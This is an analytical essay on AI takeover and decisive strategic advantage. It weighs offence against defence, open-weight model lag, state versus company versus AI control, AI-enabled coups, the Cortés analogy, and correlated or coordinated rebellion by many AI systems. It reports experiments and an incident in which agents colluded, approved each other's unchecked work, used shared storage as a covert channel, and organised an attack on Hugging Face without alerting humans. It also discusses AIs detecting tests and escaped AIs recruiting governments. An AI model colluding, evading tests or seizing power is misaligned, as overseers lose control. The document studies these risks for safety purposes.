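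A claim about takeover should compare an AI with the world that exists at the same time, so the AI of 2030 should be compared with the world of 2030, not that of 2026. Steady improvement in AI is not enough to support the first premise of the takeover argument, because some of the same improvement will go into defence. Grace expects something like this in many contests. For example, brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers, and neither side would be much better off than before.

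The world can also become easier to defeat as it hands more control to AI. Karnofsky expects companies to give AI a part in high-level decisions, and perhaps control of robots, vehicles and military drones. In 2020, a hostile AI would have found few armed machines to take over, and people still knew how to run most organisations without AI. A later world could have far better security software but be more fragile, because an attacker that got past it could turn the defenders' own machines against them.

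Defences also improve at very different speeds. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that defence planners have relied on weapons-building and scientific progress keeping pace with each other. The first of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines takes from 2020 to 2031 to build, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade. Science has meanwhile sped up. At the 1994–2016 rate of improvement, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein shapes as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold did within a few years.

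Generous and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to modify existing weapons quickly enough, and that it would be safer to keep a wide variety ready so that no single discovery defeats them all. They note that this could start an arms race. A varied arsenal would also do little against a rogue AI, which they say might be impossible to deter.

Tests of AI capability also have a baseline, though it isn't visible in the scores. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. These networks have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can attack a poorly guarded network than that it can attack one that other AI systems are watching.

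### How far ahead the leading systems are

The help weaker AI could give depends partly on how much weaker it is. Several groups estimate this by measuring how long ago the best closed model, which only its developer can run, first matched today's best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a gap of 93 days on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a general index of AI ability with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

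The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had measured for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse than the earlier closed model. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

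Hacking ability matters more than a general score in many takeover scenarios. In July, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch put the gap at six to seven months, but the two groups used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened again. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

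The leading companies are closer to one another. On Epoch's scale in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, and the margins of error overlapped. The best open-weight model scored 152. The order can change quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another general index.

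These figures are good evidence that no company had a long lead in publicly available models. They suggest that an attacker would face systems only a few months behind it, at least if progress continues in roughly the same way. In the model of attack and defence times, a lag of 93 days and a defence that takes 30 would give the leader 123 days to complete its attack. With the gap Epoch found in hacking, the leader would have seven to eight months. Nobody knows whether a takeover would take days or years, so nobody could predict the winner even with an accurate measure of the lag.

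The published gap may also be smaller than the real one. Companies don't release all their best models, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Open-weight models also tend to do better on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. A company whose AI was improving itself in secret could get much further ahead before outsiders noticed.

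A small gap also doesn't show that the weaker models would help. Criminals can download an open-weight model as easily as hospitals can, and remove its safeguards. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before everyone has similar abilities. A shorter gap therefore leaves less time to prepare for human attackers, although it gives people better tools against an AI that escapes from a leading laboratory. The scores also don't measure how many copies each side could run, or whether any of those copies would be loyal.

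The table shows how the choice of baseline affects the argument for AI takeover.

| Baseline | Is some AI able to take over? | If it tries, will it succeed? | What follows for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided humanity | This is the easiest version to defend. Hundreds of millions of human-level copies might be enough. | Not necessarily, because real defenders will have AI. The argument must also show that this AI would fail or change sides. | If it would, humanity loses control. If not, the AI may lose despite being able to defeat people without AI. |
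| Humanity with weaker AI | The answer depends on the attacker's lead and on whether the weaker AI is reliable, deployed, ready in time and loyal. | Success is more likely in a fast attack, before people can coordinate their tools or spread new defences. | Humanity may keep control even though the attacker is the most capable AI in the world. |
| Rival AI | This is the hardest version to defend. The attack has to take less time than the rivals' lag and defence time combined. | An AI that really can defeat its rivals will probably defeat people too, unless people have defences that the rivals lack. | Humanity loses control if one hostile AI wins, but may also lose it if none does, because the rivals could divide the world or ruin it in a war. |

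## Who holds the advantage: the AI, its developers or both together

Even if the AI in the million-copy case could defeat every opponent, it would still be unclear whose victory this was. The copies do the work, but the company owns them and the government can give the company orders. At least four parties could have the DSA:

- **The AI system** has it if the copies could take over even when the company and the government tried to stop them.
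- **The company** has it if the copies would take over on the directors' orders and the government could not prevent it.
- **The state** has it if the government can make the company use the AI as it wishes.
- **A group of people and AI copies** has it if they could take over together, but no member could do so against the others' resistance.

To tell whether the state, the company or the AI holds the advantage, we can suppose that their aims conflict and ask whose aim prevails. For example, the president might order the company to shut down a rival country's power grid, and the directors might refuse. If the president can replace the directors and the attack goes ahead, the state has the advantage over the company. If the directors can use the AI's copies to lock the president out of the government's systems, the company has the advantage. If the president and the directors both order the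 copies to stop and the copies carry on, the AI has the advantage.

The test looks at what happens when others resist, so it fits the definition of power that Stead and Hobbs take from Weber. They describe the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of what is to come.

When an AI and its developers have the same aims, their behaviour doesn't show which of them holds the advantage. A company whose AI has obeyed every order for a year may control it, or may never have given an order that conflicted with the AI's aims. Developers can stage small conflicts, for instance by ordering a copy to shut down halfway through a task. But Rendall and colleagues point out that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Obedience in a staged conflict is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do in a real one.

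Other parties may matter too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Stead and Hobbs. If the company in our case rents its data centres from one of them, that provider might be able to switch off all million copies.

### The state that wins the race

A government that races to build superintelligence expects the state to hold the advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race make racing self-defeating. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival.

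A decisive strategic advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, because the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

If superintelligence did meet these conditions, a rival would have good reason to attack before it was finished. The rival might use hacking or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading state to avoid this danger:

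- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them.
- It might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Better security can keep spies from stealing the AI and erasing the lead, but it also gives the rival more reason to use force.

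Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States striking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, developing superintelligence is less likely to provoke rivals, but it would also give its developer less of an advantage.

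A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the state is to lose control, but argue that if the assumptions behind racing are true, losing control would be both more dangerous and more likely. An AI able to overwhelm other great powers would also threaten the state that built it. Loss of control would be more likely because a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, and methods for controlling one system may not work on a far stronger one built weeks later.

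If people succeed in controlling the AI, those in charge of it, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country has over its rivals. This would make a coup far easier, so Americans who supported the race to protect democracy from China might lose democracy in their own country.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might decide to race to build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so building looks safer. But suppose that, if the AI stays under control, there is also a 15% chance that a few officials use it to end democracy. For a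 citizen who considers that equally bad, the total risk from building is 10% + (90% × 15%) = 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk from holding back.

In one model, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. These scores are for states, and a project leader's may differ. A leader who expected to rule the country afterwards might score racing alone at 12, and would then want to race whatever the rival did. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on who decides and what they expect to control.

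### Aligned with whom

An AI whose goals match those of its controllers would not take over for itself, but it might do so for them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung present this as a dilemma about any AI able to dominate humanity. If the AI is misaligned, it may use this ability for its own goals. If it is aligned, whoever controls it has the same ability, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power.

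How bad the second possibility is depends on the alignment target, the group whose goals the AI is meant to serve. An AI aligned to a company's board gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and nothing limits how far it may frustrate them, whereas an AI aligned to every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out. Alignment therefore doesn't by definition lead to misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a tradeoff between the two dangers that varies with the method and the circumstances.

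A goal of serving everyone is hard to specify because people want incompatible things, so someone has to decide how the AI weighs their wishes. If the company's engineers can change that weighting whenever they like, the engineers' aims would prevail in a conflict, even though the AI officially serves everyone.

Alignment can also lapse. An AI is statically aligned with someone if their goals agree now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep following that person's as they change. For example, a president and an AI might both want to win a war, but after a year the president wants peace. A dynamically aligned AI stops fighting, but one that was only statically aligned may continue, and if nobody can stop it, the president no longer has the advantage. Dynamic alignment keeps the president in control, but it would also be more useful to a president who wanted to become a dictator, who would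 need the AI to stay obedient as a long plan changed.

Partial alignment might prevent both a takeover by an AI and a takeover by people using one. An AI could be aligned well enough not to seize power itself but be too unreliable to help someone else seize it. Partial alignment could also allow both, because an AI that follows orders only sometimes might follow one catastrophic order and later turn on the person who gave it.

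Control of the AI can also change hands quickly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that safety training produced. A thief who copied the model could retrain it to serve new goals, much as its designers could. The company in the million-copy case might lose its exclusive advantage overnight if a foreign intelligence service stole the model and had enough chips to run it.

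### Using AI to seize a state

In *AI-enabled coups*, the research group Forethought studied how a few people could take over their own country. If AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials rulers have always relied on, a much smaller group might succeed.

For a plot to succeed, the AI must be both capable enough and on the plotters' side. Forethought is concerned about three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that answer to the leader rather than the law. Developers might build in a secret loyalty, which the AI could pass on to later systems it helped design. Or a few people inside a company or government might have sole use of the best AI for planning, weapons design and hacking, so nobody else could match them.

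Coup plotters would still depend on other people, though often they would only need those people not to pay attention. An AI with a secret loyalty can't command an army until somebody installs it, so generals have to trust it and inspectors have to miss the loyalty. A president who wants openly loyal AI systems needs a legislature and courts that allow them. People who have no AI of their own could still stop a coup at these points, but most of these chances come before the coup begins.

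*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that the smallest group able to cause serious political disruption will shrink as competitors and open models reach similar hacking ability. This is plausible for disruption, but the same spread of ability would make it harder to hold a country, because it would end any group's sole use of the best AI and give the courts, the army and rival plotters better tools to resist with.

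A successful plotter might not keep the advantage. One reader of the Forethought report commented that someone attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and can't easily use people to supervise it. If the new dictator replaced the officers with the AI and it then refused an order to shrink the army, nobody would be left who could make it obey.

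The same reader remarked that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, this would suggest that alignment was working. It would be some evidence, but a misaligned AI might also find a human figurehead useful, at least until it had enough robots to do without human labour. How the AI acted when it first seriously disagreed with that person would be better evidence.

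### Cortés and his allies

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a test case for deciding who holds an advantage when one side is a coalition. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Two years later his side, which by then included about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan.

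On one reading, the Spaniards themselves held the advantage. Kokotajlo credits their victory to moderately better technology and skill in strategy and diplomacy, and concludes that a small AI might take over the world without an enormous lead. When a reader of Grace's guide to *Superintelligence* objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers, Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, and that it might advise one side in a world war and somehow be in charge by the end.

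In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend also explains the Spanish conquest of Mexico mainly by technology, in which she includes ships, horses, steel, navigation and printing as well as guns. She argues that the Mexicans quickly recognised the technological gap and responded intelligently, and she sees little evidence for the old story that they took the Spaniards for gods.

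On the other reading, the advantage belonged to the coalition, or even to its Indigenous members. *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, by the anthropologist Ross Hassig, concludes that the conquest was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. The historian Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that fewer than 1% of the besiegers were Spaniards.

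Asking who was necessary doesn't settle who held the advantage. Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without his allies, but the most important of them, the city-state of Tlaxcala, had resisted the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them. Asking whose aims prevailed when they conflicted is more informative, and the answer changes over time.

In September 1519, Tlaxcala and Cortés were at war. After several battles he had about 250 Spaniards left, some of them unfit to fight, and ten wounded horses. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, judges that Cortés would inevitably have been defeated if the war had continued. He survived because Tlaxcala's rulers, who were divided and had suffered heavy losses, chose to make peace.

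Cortés still could not command his allies in the summer of 1521. On 30 June, the defenders of Tenochtitlan captured 68 Spaniards, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. Hassig notes that they suffered no consequences for leaving. They returned in July, when the defenders were losing.

Shortly before the siege, Cortés hanged the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl, supposedly for desertion. This doesn't show that Cortés could have prevailed over Tlaxcala, because according to the usual account, Tlaxcala's rulers supported the hanging, and Xicotencatl had long opposed their alliance with the Spaniards.

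Even victory did not give the Spaniards control of Mexico. According to Restall, Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were poised to dominate the region when the city fell, and campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. Spain eventually ruled Mexico and broke treaties with its allies, though Tlaxcala negotiated a degree of self-government that lasted for the rest of the century.

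If having a DSA requires being able to defeat one's own allies, Cortés did not have one in 1519 or 1521. The coalition had a decisive advantage over the Aztecs, and Spain later gained one over its coalition partners, helped by reinforcements and epidemics that killed Indigenous people on every side. Kokotajlo's comparison still supports the weaker claim that a small party can join a coalition as a junior member and end up ruling it. However, this takes time, and the other members have opportunities to prevent it.

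In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo suggests why Tlaxcala didn't use those opportunities. Mexican empires taxed the cities they defeated but mostly left them to run their own politics, religion and economy. The Spaniards were bringing far more direct rule, so their allies misjudged what they were helping to create. A government allied with an AI could make the same mistake if it expected the AI to want what human allies want, such as money or territory.

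Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI trying to escape might send copies of its code to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Like Tlaxcala, a government that accepted would have the most influence before the victory, while the AI still needed its soldiers and factories. The AI might also have dozens of governments to choose from, while each government might know of only one AI making the offer.

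### Two claims about one system

People can say both "the United States would have a DSA" and "the AI would have a DSA" about the same machine, because the two claims describe different contests. A general who makes the first claim is treating the AI as an American weapon against other states, while an AI safety researcher who makes the second is treating the AI as a contestant and the United States as one of its opponents.

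The claims can't both be true if the United States and the AI come into conflict. If the United States had complete world domination, it could impose its will on the AI, and the AI could not impose its will on the United States. The general's claim is therefore true only if the AI does as it is told, a condition the general doesn't state.

An AI and its human partners may also hold the advantage only together. Suppose the AI can locate every Russian and Chinese submarine but only the US Navy can sink them. Together they could disarm both rivals, which might give them a strategic monopoly. If they stopped cooperating, the AI couldn't sink the submarines and the navy couldn't find them all, so either could block the use of their advantage.

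The atomic bomb raised this problem differently, because the people who built it had aims but the bomb itself did not. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses to Germany. Grace found the scenario plausible but noted that it would have been hard for any small group involved to dominate the world that way. The physicists at Los Alamos could not have used the bombs against the wishes of the president and the air force.

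If an AI could take over alone, a person whom it reliably obeyed could take over too, by ordering it to. The reverse inference is less safe, because a state's advantage may depend on its own missiles, factories and soldiers as well as on its AI. Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI able to overwhelm rival powers would also threaten its own state, but this holds only if the AI could do without the state's help or take what it needed. That assumption is easier to defend if the state has already connected the AI to its weapons, which a state in a close race would be under pressure to do.

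*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes three tasks for an American national project, which would have to turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, keep control of the AI, and prevent an authoritarian seizure of power at home. If the project managed only the first, the advantage would belong to the AI or to whoever seized power.

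## Advantage held by many AI systems together

Several AI systems might be able to take over together even if none could do it alone. To cover such cases, Carlsmith distinguished four types of DSA in 2024. An AI agent has a unilateral DSA if it could take over without help from other AI agents. A group of agents has a coordination DSA if its members could cooperate and would succeed by doing so. A correlation DSA exists when people would lose control if enough agents sought power in the same period, even without cooperating. It is short-term if the attempts would have to fall close together, and long-term if people would lose control even with the attempts spread over a relatively long time.

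If two unrelated AIs escape from laboratories a few days apart and spread through data centres in different countries, people have to deal with both at once. With six months between the escapes, people may have recovered from the first before the second begins.

| Type | What must be true for it to exist | What must happen for it to end in disaster | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could defeat everyone else, including other AI systems. | That agent tries. | Spread power widely and keep improving defences, so that no agent is ever strong enough. |
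| Coordination | A group could defeat everyone else, and its members can agree on a joint attempt and carry it out. | The members all decide to try, and they coordinate. | Rely less on AI agents for defence, and stop agents from planning together unobserved. |
| Short-term correlation | People could not recover if enough agents sought power within, say, a few days. | Enough agents do so in that time, for whatever reasons. | Make the agents' choices less alike, and learn to contain several attempts at once. |
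| Long-term correlation | People could not recover even if the attempts came months apart. | Enough agents try at some point in those months. | Notice and undo each attempt before the next. |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single agent from having a DSA, and should try. A coordination DSA is harder to prevent, because people will probably use AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and the two groups together may be strong enough to win. Cutting off their communications could still keep them from coordinating, but it would not remove a short-term correlation DSA. A long-term correlation DSA is easier to prevent than a short-term one, because people have more time to respond to each attempt. But if one exists, it is more dangerous, because the AIs' attempts need only loosely coincide.

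When many AI systems share the advantage, a different part of the takeover argument needs the most support. It is easier to defend the premise that some AI system or group could take over, since no member has to outmatch the whole world, but harder to defend the premise that it will try, because several systems would have to try in the same period.

Carlsmith admits that "correlation DSA" stretches the term, since agents that don't coordinate have no common strategy. They might even be fighting one another, and none of them has to end up in charge. Nobody in this situation has an advantage sufficient for world domination, as Bostrom's definition requires. A correlation DSA is a weakness in humanity's position that many agents could exploit.

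### Being enough to win and being able to win

Suppose five AI systems each control 15% of the forces that would decide a conflict, people control the other 25%, and a side needs 60% to win. Any four of the systems would win if they fought together, but it doesn't follow that any four are able to win.

Game theorists call a coalition effective for an outcome if its members have a joint plan that secures the outcome whatever everyone else does. In symbols, coalition *C* is effective for outcome *X* if

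there is a plan s_C such that, for every response s_R by the rest, (s_C, s_R) leads to *X*.

An effective coalition needs a plan, chosen in advance, that works against every response. If a goalkeeper announced which way he would dive, a footballer taking a penalty could beat him by kicking the other way, but no single kick beats every dive. Likewise, four AI systems might win if people reacted slowly, but lose if people cut the power to their data centres within an hour. Those four systems would not be an effective coalition, even though they could win in some circumstances.

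Even an effective coalition may be unable to use its strength, because the definition requires only that a winning plan exists, not that the members know it. Similarly, some sequence of turns will open any combination safe, but that doesn't help a burglar who doesn't know the combination. The members must also agree on one plan. For example, an attack by four systems might succeed on either Monday or Tuesday, but only if all four act on the same day. If each picks one of the two days at random, without communicating, the chance that they all pick the same day is one in eight.

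The systems also have to trust one another. A system that joins needs at least three of the other four to join. If it thinks each has an independent 50% chance of joining, the chance of enough support is only 31%. At 90% each, it is 95%. The systems must also agree on what happens after they win and believe that the agreement will last. Spain broke its treaties with the allies who had helped Cortés, and an AI that expected similar treatment from a stronger partner would have reason to stay out.

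People don't need all five systems to be loyal. If any two refuse to join, the other three have only 45% of the forces.

### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose now that the five systems can't communicate, that each tries to seize power in a given week with probability 0.1, and that people lose control if at least four try. If the systems decide independently, the chance of this is

5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00046,

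or about 0.0005. If their choices are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them try or none does, the chance is 0.1. That is more than 200 times as high, although no individual system has become more likely to rebel.

Even a weak correlation removes most of the protection. Suppose that with probability *r* all five make the same choice, and otherwise each decides independently. The chance of disaster is then 0.1*r* + 0.00046(1 − *r*), and *r* is also the correlation between any two systems. The chance is about 1% when *r* is 0.1 and about 5% when *r* is 0.5. Other patterns of correlation would give different figures, but the figure for independent systems is a poor estimate of any of them.

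The chance that rebellions overlap also depends on how long people take to contain each one. Suppose four systems will each rebel once, on a random date in the same year. If containing a rebellion takes a month, the chance that all four are under way at once is about 0.2%. If it takes six months, the chance is 31%.

These sums also complicate Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for several surviving AI systems over one. They use a one in ten chance that an AI shares human values. If five systems acquire their values independently, the chance that at least two share ours, which is enough to block the rest, is then about 8%, slightly worse than the 10% chance with a single ruling AI. If each has an even chance of sharing our values, five systems give an 81% chance of safety and one gives 50%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do say that the benefit depends on a critical mass of aligned systems. The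 calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes all the misaligned systems would join forces. But if the five are copies with the same values, having five is no safer than having one.

### Whether AI systems choose alike

Identical copies of an AI system will make the same choice if they receive the same input and their computation involves no randomness. Models from different companies also have much in common, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. A war or natural disaster could also align their choices by making seizing power look more promising to many systems at once. One AI's visible attempt might lead others to join in without any earlier agreement, because they hope for a share of the gains or fear that people would crack down on all AI systems if the attempt failed. In that case, it would be hard to distinguish correlation from coordination.

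Experiments show that language models give the same answer as each other far more often than people do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to answer open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. With no reward for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. With a reward, those rates rose to 72% and 31%. Pairs of different models agreed 37% of the time without the reward and 53% with it.

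The models did this partly by reasoning about the other player. When asked for any positive number, they said "1" in about 6% of answers, but when they were trying to match, they said it in 79%. Four systems choosing between Monday and Tuesday might therefore all pick the same day much more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. But the models were worse than people at deliberately giving different answers. Copies rewarded for differing still matched 27% of the time, compared with about 4% for people. AI systems might therefore do badly in an attack that required each of them to take a different target.

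Models also often make the same mistakes. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations among people usually range from 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts.

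A government that buys its AI from three companies may therefore get much less independence than it expects, and the problem may grow as models improve. But getting a fact wrong is very different from deciding to seize power, which depends on an AI's goals as well as its reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models are similarly rational when they compete, but that their cooperation differs by developer and model generation. This is mildly reassuring about a mixture of models from different companies, but not about copies of one model.

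### Whether AI systems can coordinate

Choosing alike doesn't help much when agents have different roles. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and can switch a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and has to guess the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10, so the light is useful only if both give it the same meaning. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5 and is the best choice with an unfamiliar partner.

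Leading models from different developers scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean a cat while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made it play worse. As Alice, it then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

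This weakness may not last. Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a shared text of general coordination principles, and the models scored better across a range of games. AI systems could learn similar principles from ordinary training, even if no one intends to help them conspire.

Being copies may help AIs trust each other more than it helps them signal to each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. All but the oldest model betrayed their partner essentially every time. When told how similar their partner was to them, six of the nine went from always betraying at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. An AI that expects its partner to reason as it does can expect cooperation in return. Each figure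 rests on only ten trials, but if the result holds in more serious situations, copies could overcome the doubts that might keep five unrelated systems from acting.

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody designed for that purpose. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and told each that a storage space they all shared was its own. Two of the agents needed each other's results, but no instruction mentioned that other agents existed. Agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 trials, but in only one of 50 when the researchers removed a routine instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. When each agent had separate storage, the two agents never both reached the right answer. Separating the storage can thus be enough to prevent coordination,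 but only if the designers realise that agents could use it to communicate.

Agents that have started to cooperate against their instructions may be hard to stop. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had begun to approve each other's unchecked work because approval earned a reward. They kept doing so after Cahyono told them that the reward had stopped. Replacing one agent stopped the collusion, but while the reward remained, the other agent began to collude with its new partner, even if that partner was a different model. Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion every time.

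The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that coordination can happen on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had organised themselves, and that some gave up their own tasks to help the group. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one model, so the attack is weaker evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

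### One system or a million

Whether a million copies of a model have a unilateral or a coordination DSA depends on how we count agents. Carlsmith treats AI instances as one agent if they share a lineage and are working towards the same results in the world, described without reference to any particular instance. Copies of a model can meet both conditions, and so can later versions that keep its goals and new systems that it trains to share them. Two AI systems from different laboratories are separate agents even if their goals happen to match.

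Carlsmith compares this to cloning a person. If you are selfish, your clone is a separate agent, because each of you wants good things for yourself. If you care only about reducing poverty, wherever it occurs, you and your clone count as one agent. A friend with the same concern still counts as a separate agent, because the two of you don't share an origin.

By this rule, the million copies in our test case are a single agent if they all want the same thing, such as to prove as many theorems as possible. If each copy wants to keep itself running, they are a million agents and could take over only by coordinating. An outside observer may be unable to tell which is true, because copies with either goal could behave identically until there were too few data centres to run them all.

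The rule also makes coordination look easier than it is. Copies with a common goal may still fail to agree on what a signal means, as copies of GPT-5.2 did. Separate agents, however, may work together smoothly if they have good communications and compatible aims. It therefore seems best to count copies differently depending on the question. We should treat them as close to one agent when we ask whether they would want to take over, since a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. To judge whether they could carry out a plan, we should treat them as many agents and look at what each copy knows and which others it can reach.

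### The comparison with armies

Groups of people already have advantages of this kind. The world's soldiers control nearly all its heavy weapons and would win if they all turned on everyone else. Few people worry about this, so a critic can ask why we should worry about a similar advantage held by AI systems. Carlsmith raises this comparison and asks how much of our comfort depends on soldiers having decent motives, how much depends on other restraints, and whether those restraints would apply to AI.

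Strictly speaking, the world's soldiers probably don't have a coordination DSA, because armies that exist to fight one another could hardly agree on a joint plan. A single country's army often can agree on one, as Myanmar's did in February 2021, when its generals overthrew the elected government. A million copies of one AI, managed by one company, look more like a national army than like all the world's soldiers.

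Conflicting interests help restrain soldiers from seizing power, even within one army. Officers compete for promotion, soldiers from different regions and religions distrust each other, and a successful coup may lead to a fight over who rules. AI systems with different goals would face similar problems, though they might agree in advance to divide what they won. Copies that all wanted the same result would not need such an agreement.

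Soldiers also have ties to civilians, including their parents and children, and most will return to civilian life. An AI has no family, but training might make it care about people, and then it might refuse to harm them. A soldier's family ties don't depend on training, but the AI's restraint would, so it can't serve as a backup if the training fails.

Of the restraints on a group trying to seize power, mutual suspicion may change most when the group is made up of AI systems. Anyone who plans a coup has to approach people who might report it. If each of 500 soldiers has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 0.7%. If 500 copies of an AI have the same 1% chance but all decide alike, the chance that they all keep quiet is 99%. In the July incident, some agents had ethical doubts, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human.

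The same similarity could help developers defend against a plot by AIs. They could send a few copies false invitations to join one and learn how the rest would probably respond. An AI can't easily tell whether such an invitation comes from another AI or from its own developer, and agents in the July incident worried about impersonation even among themselves. The method would fail if the copies recognised the invitations as tests, and because they think alike, they might all do so.

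## Being able to win and being willing to try

Most national armies could overthrow their governments within a week, yet in any given week almost none of them try. An AI could likewise have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and never use it. People usually describe an AI with a DSA as one that would take over if it tried. Philosophers have long analysed abilities with sentences of this form, and the counterexamples to those analyses show where the wording can mislead.

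### What "it would succeed if it tried" means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the most prominent theory of this kind is the conditional analysis. It holds that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. For takeover, this becomes:

An AI has a DSA if and only if it would take over the world if it tried to.

An advantage can exist without anyone using it. In the same way, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did.

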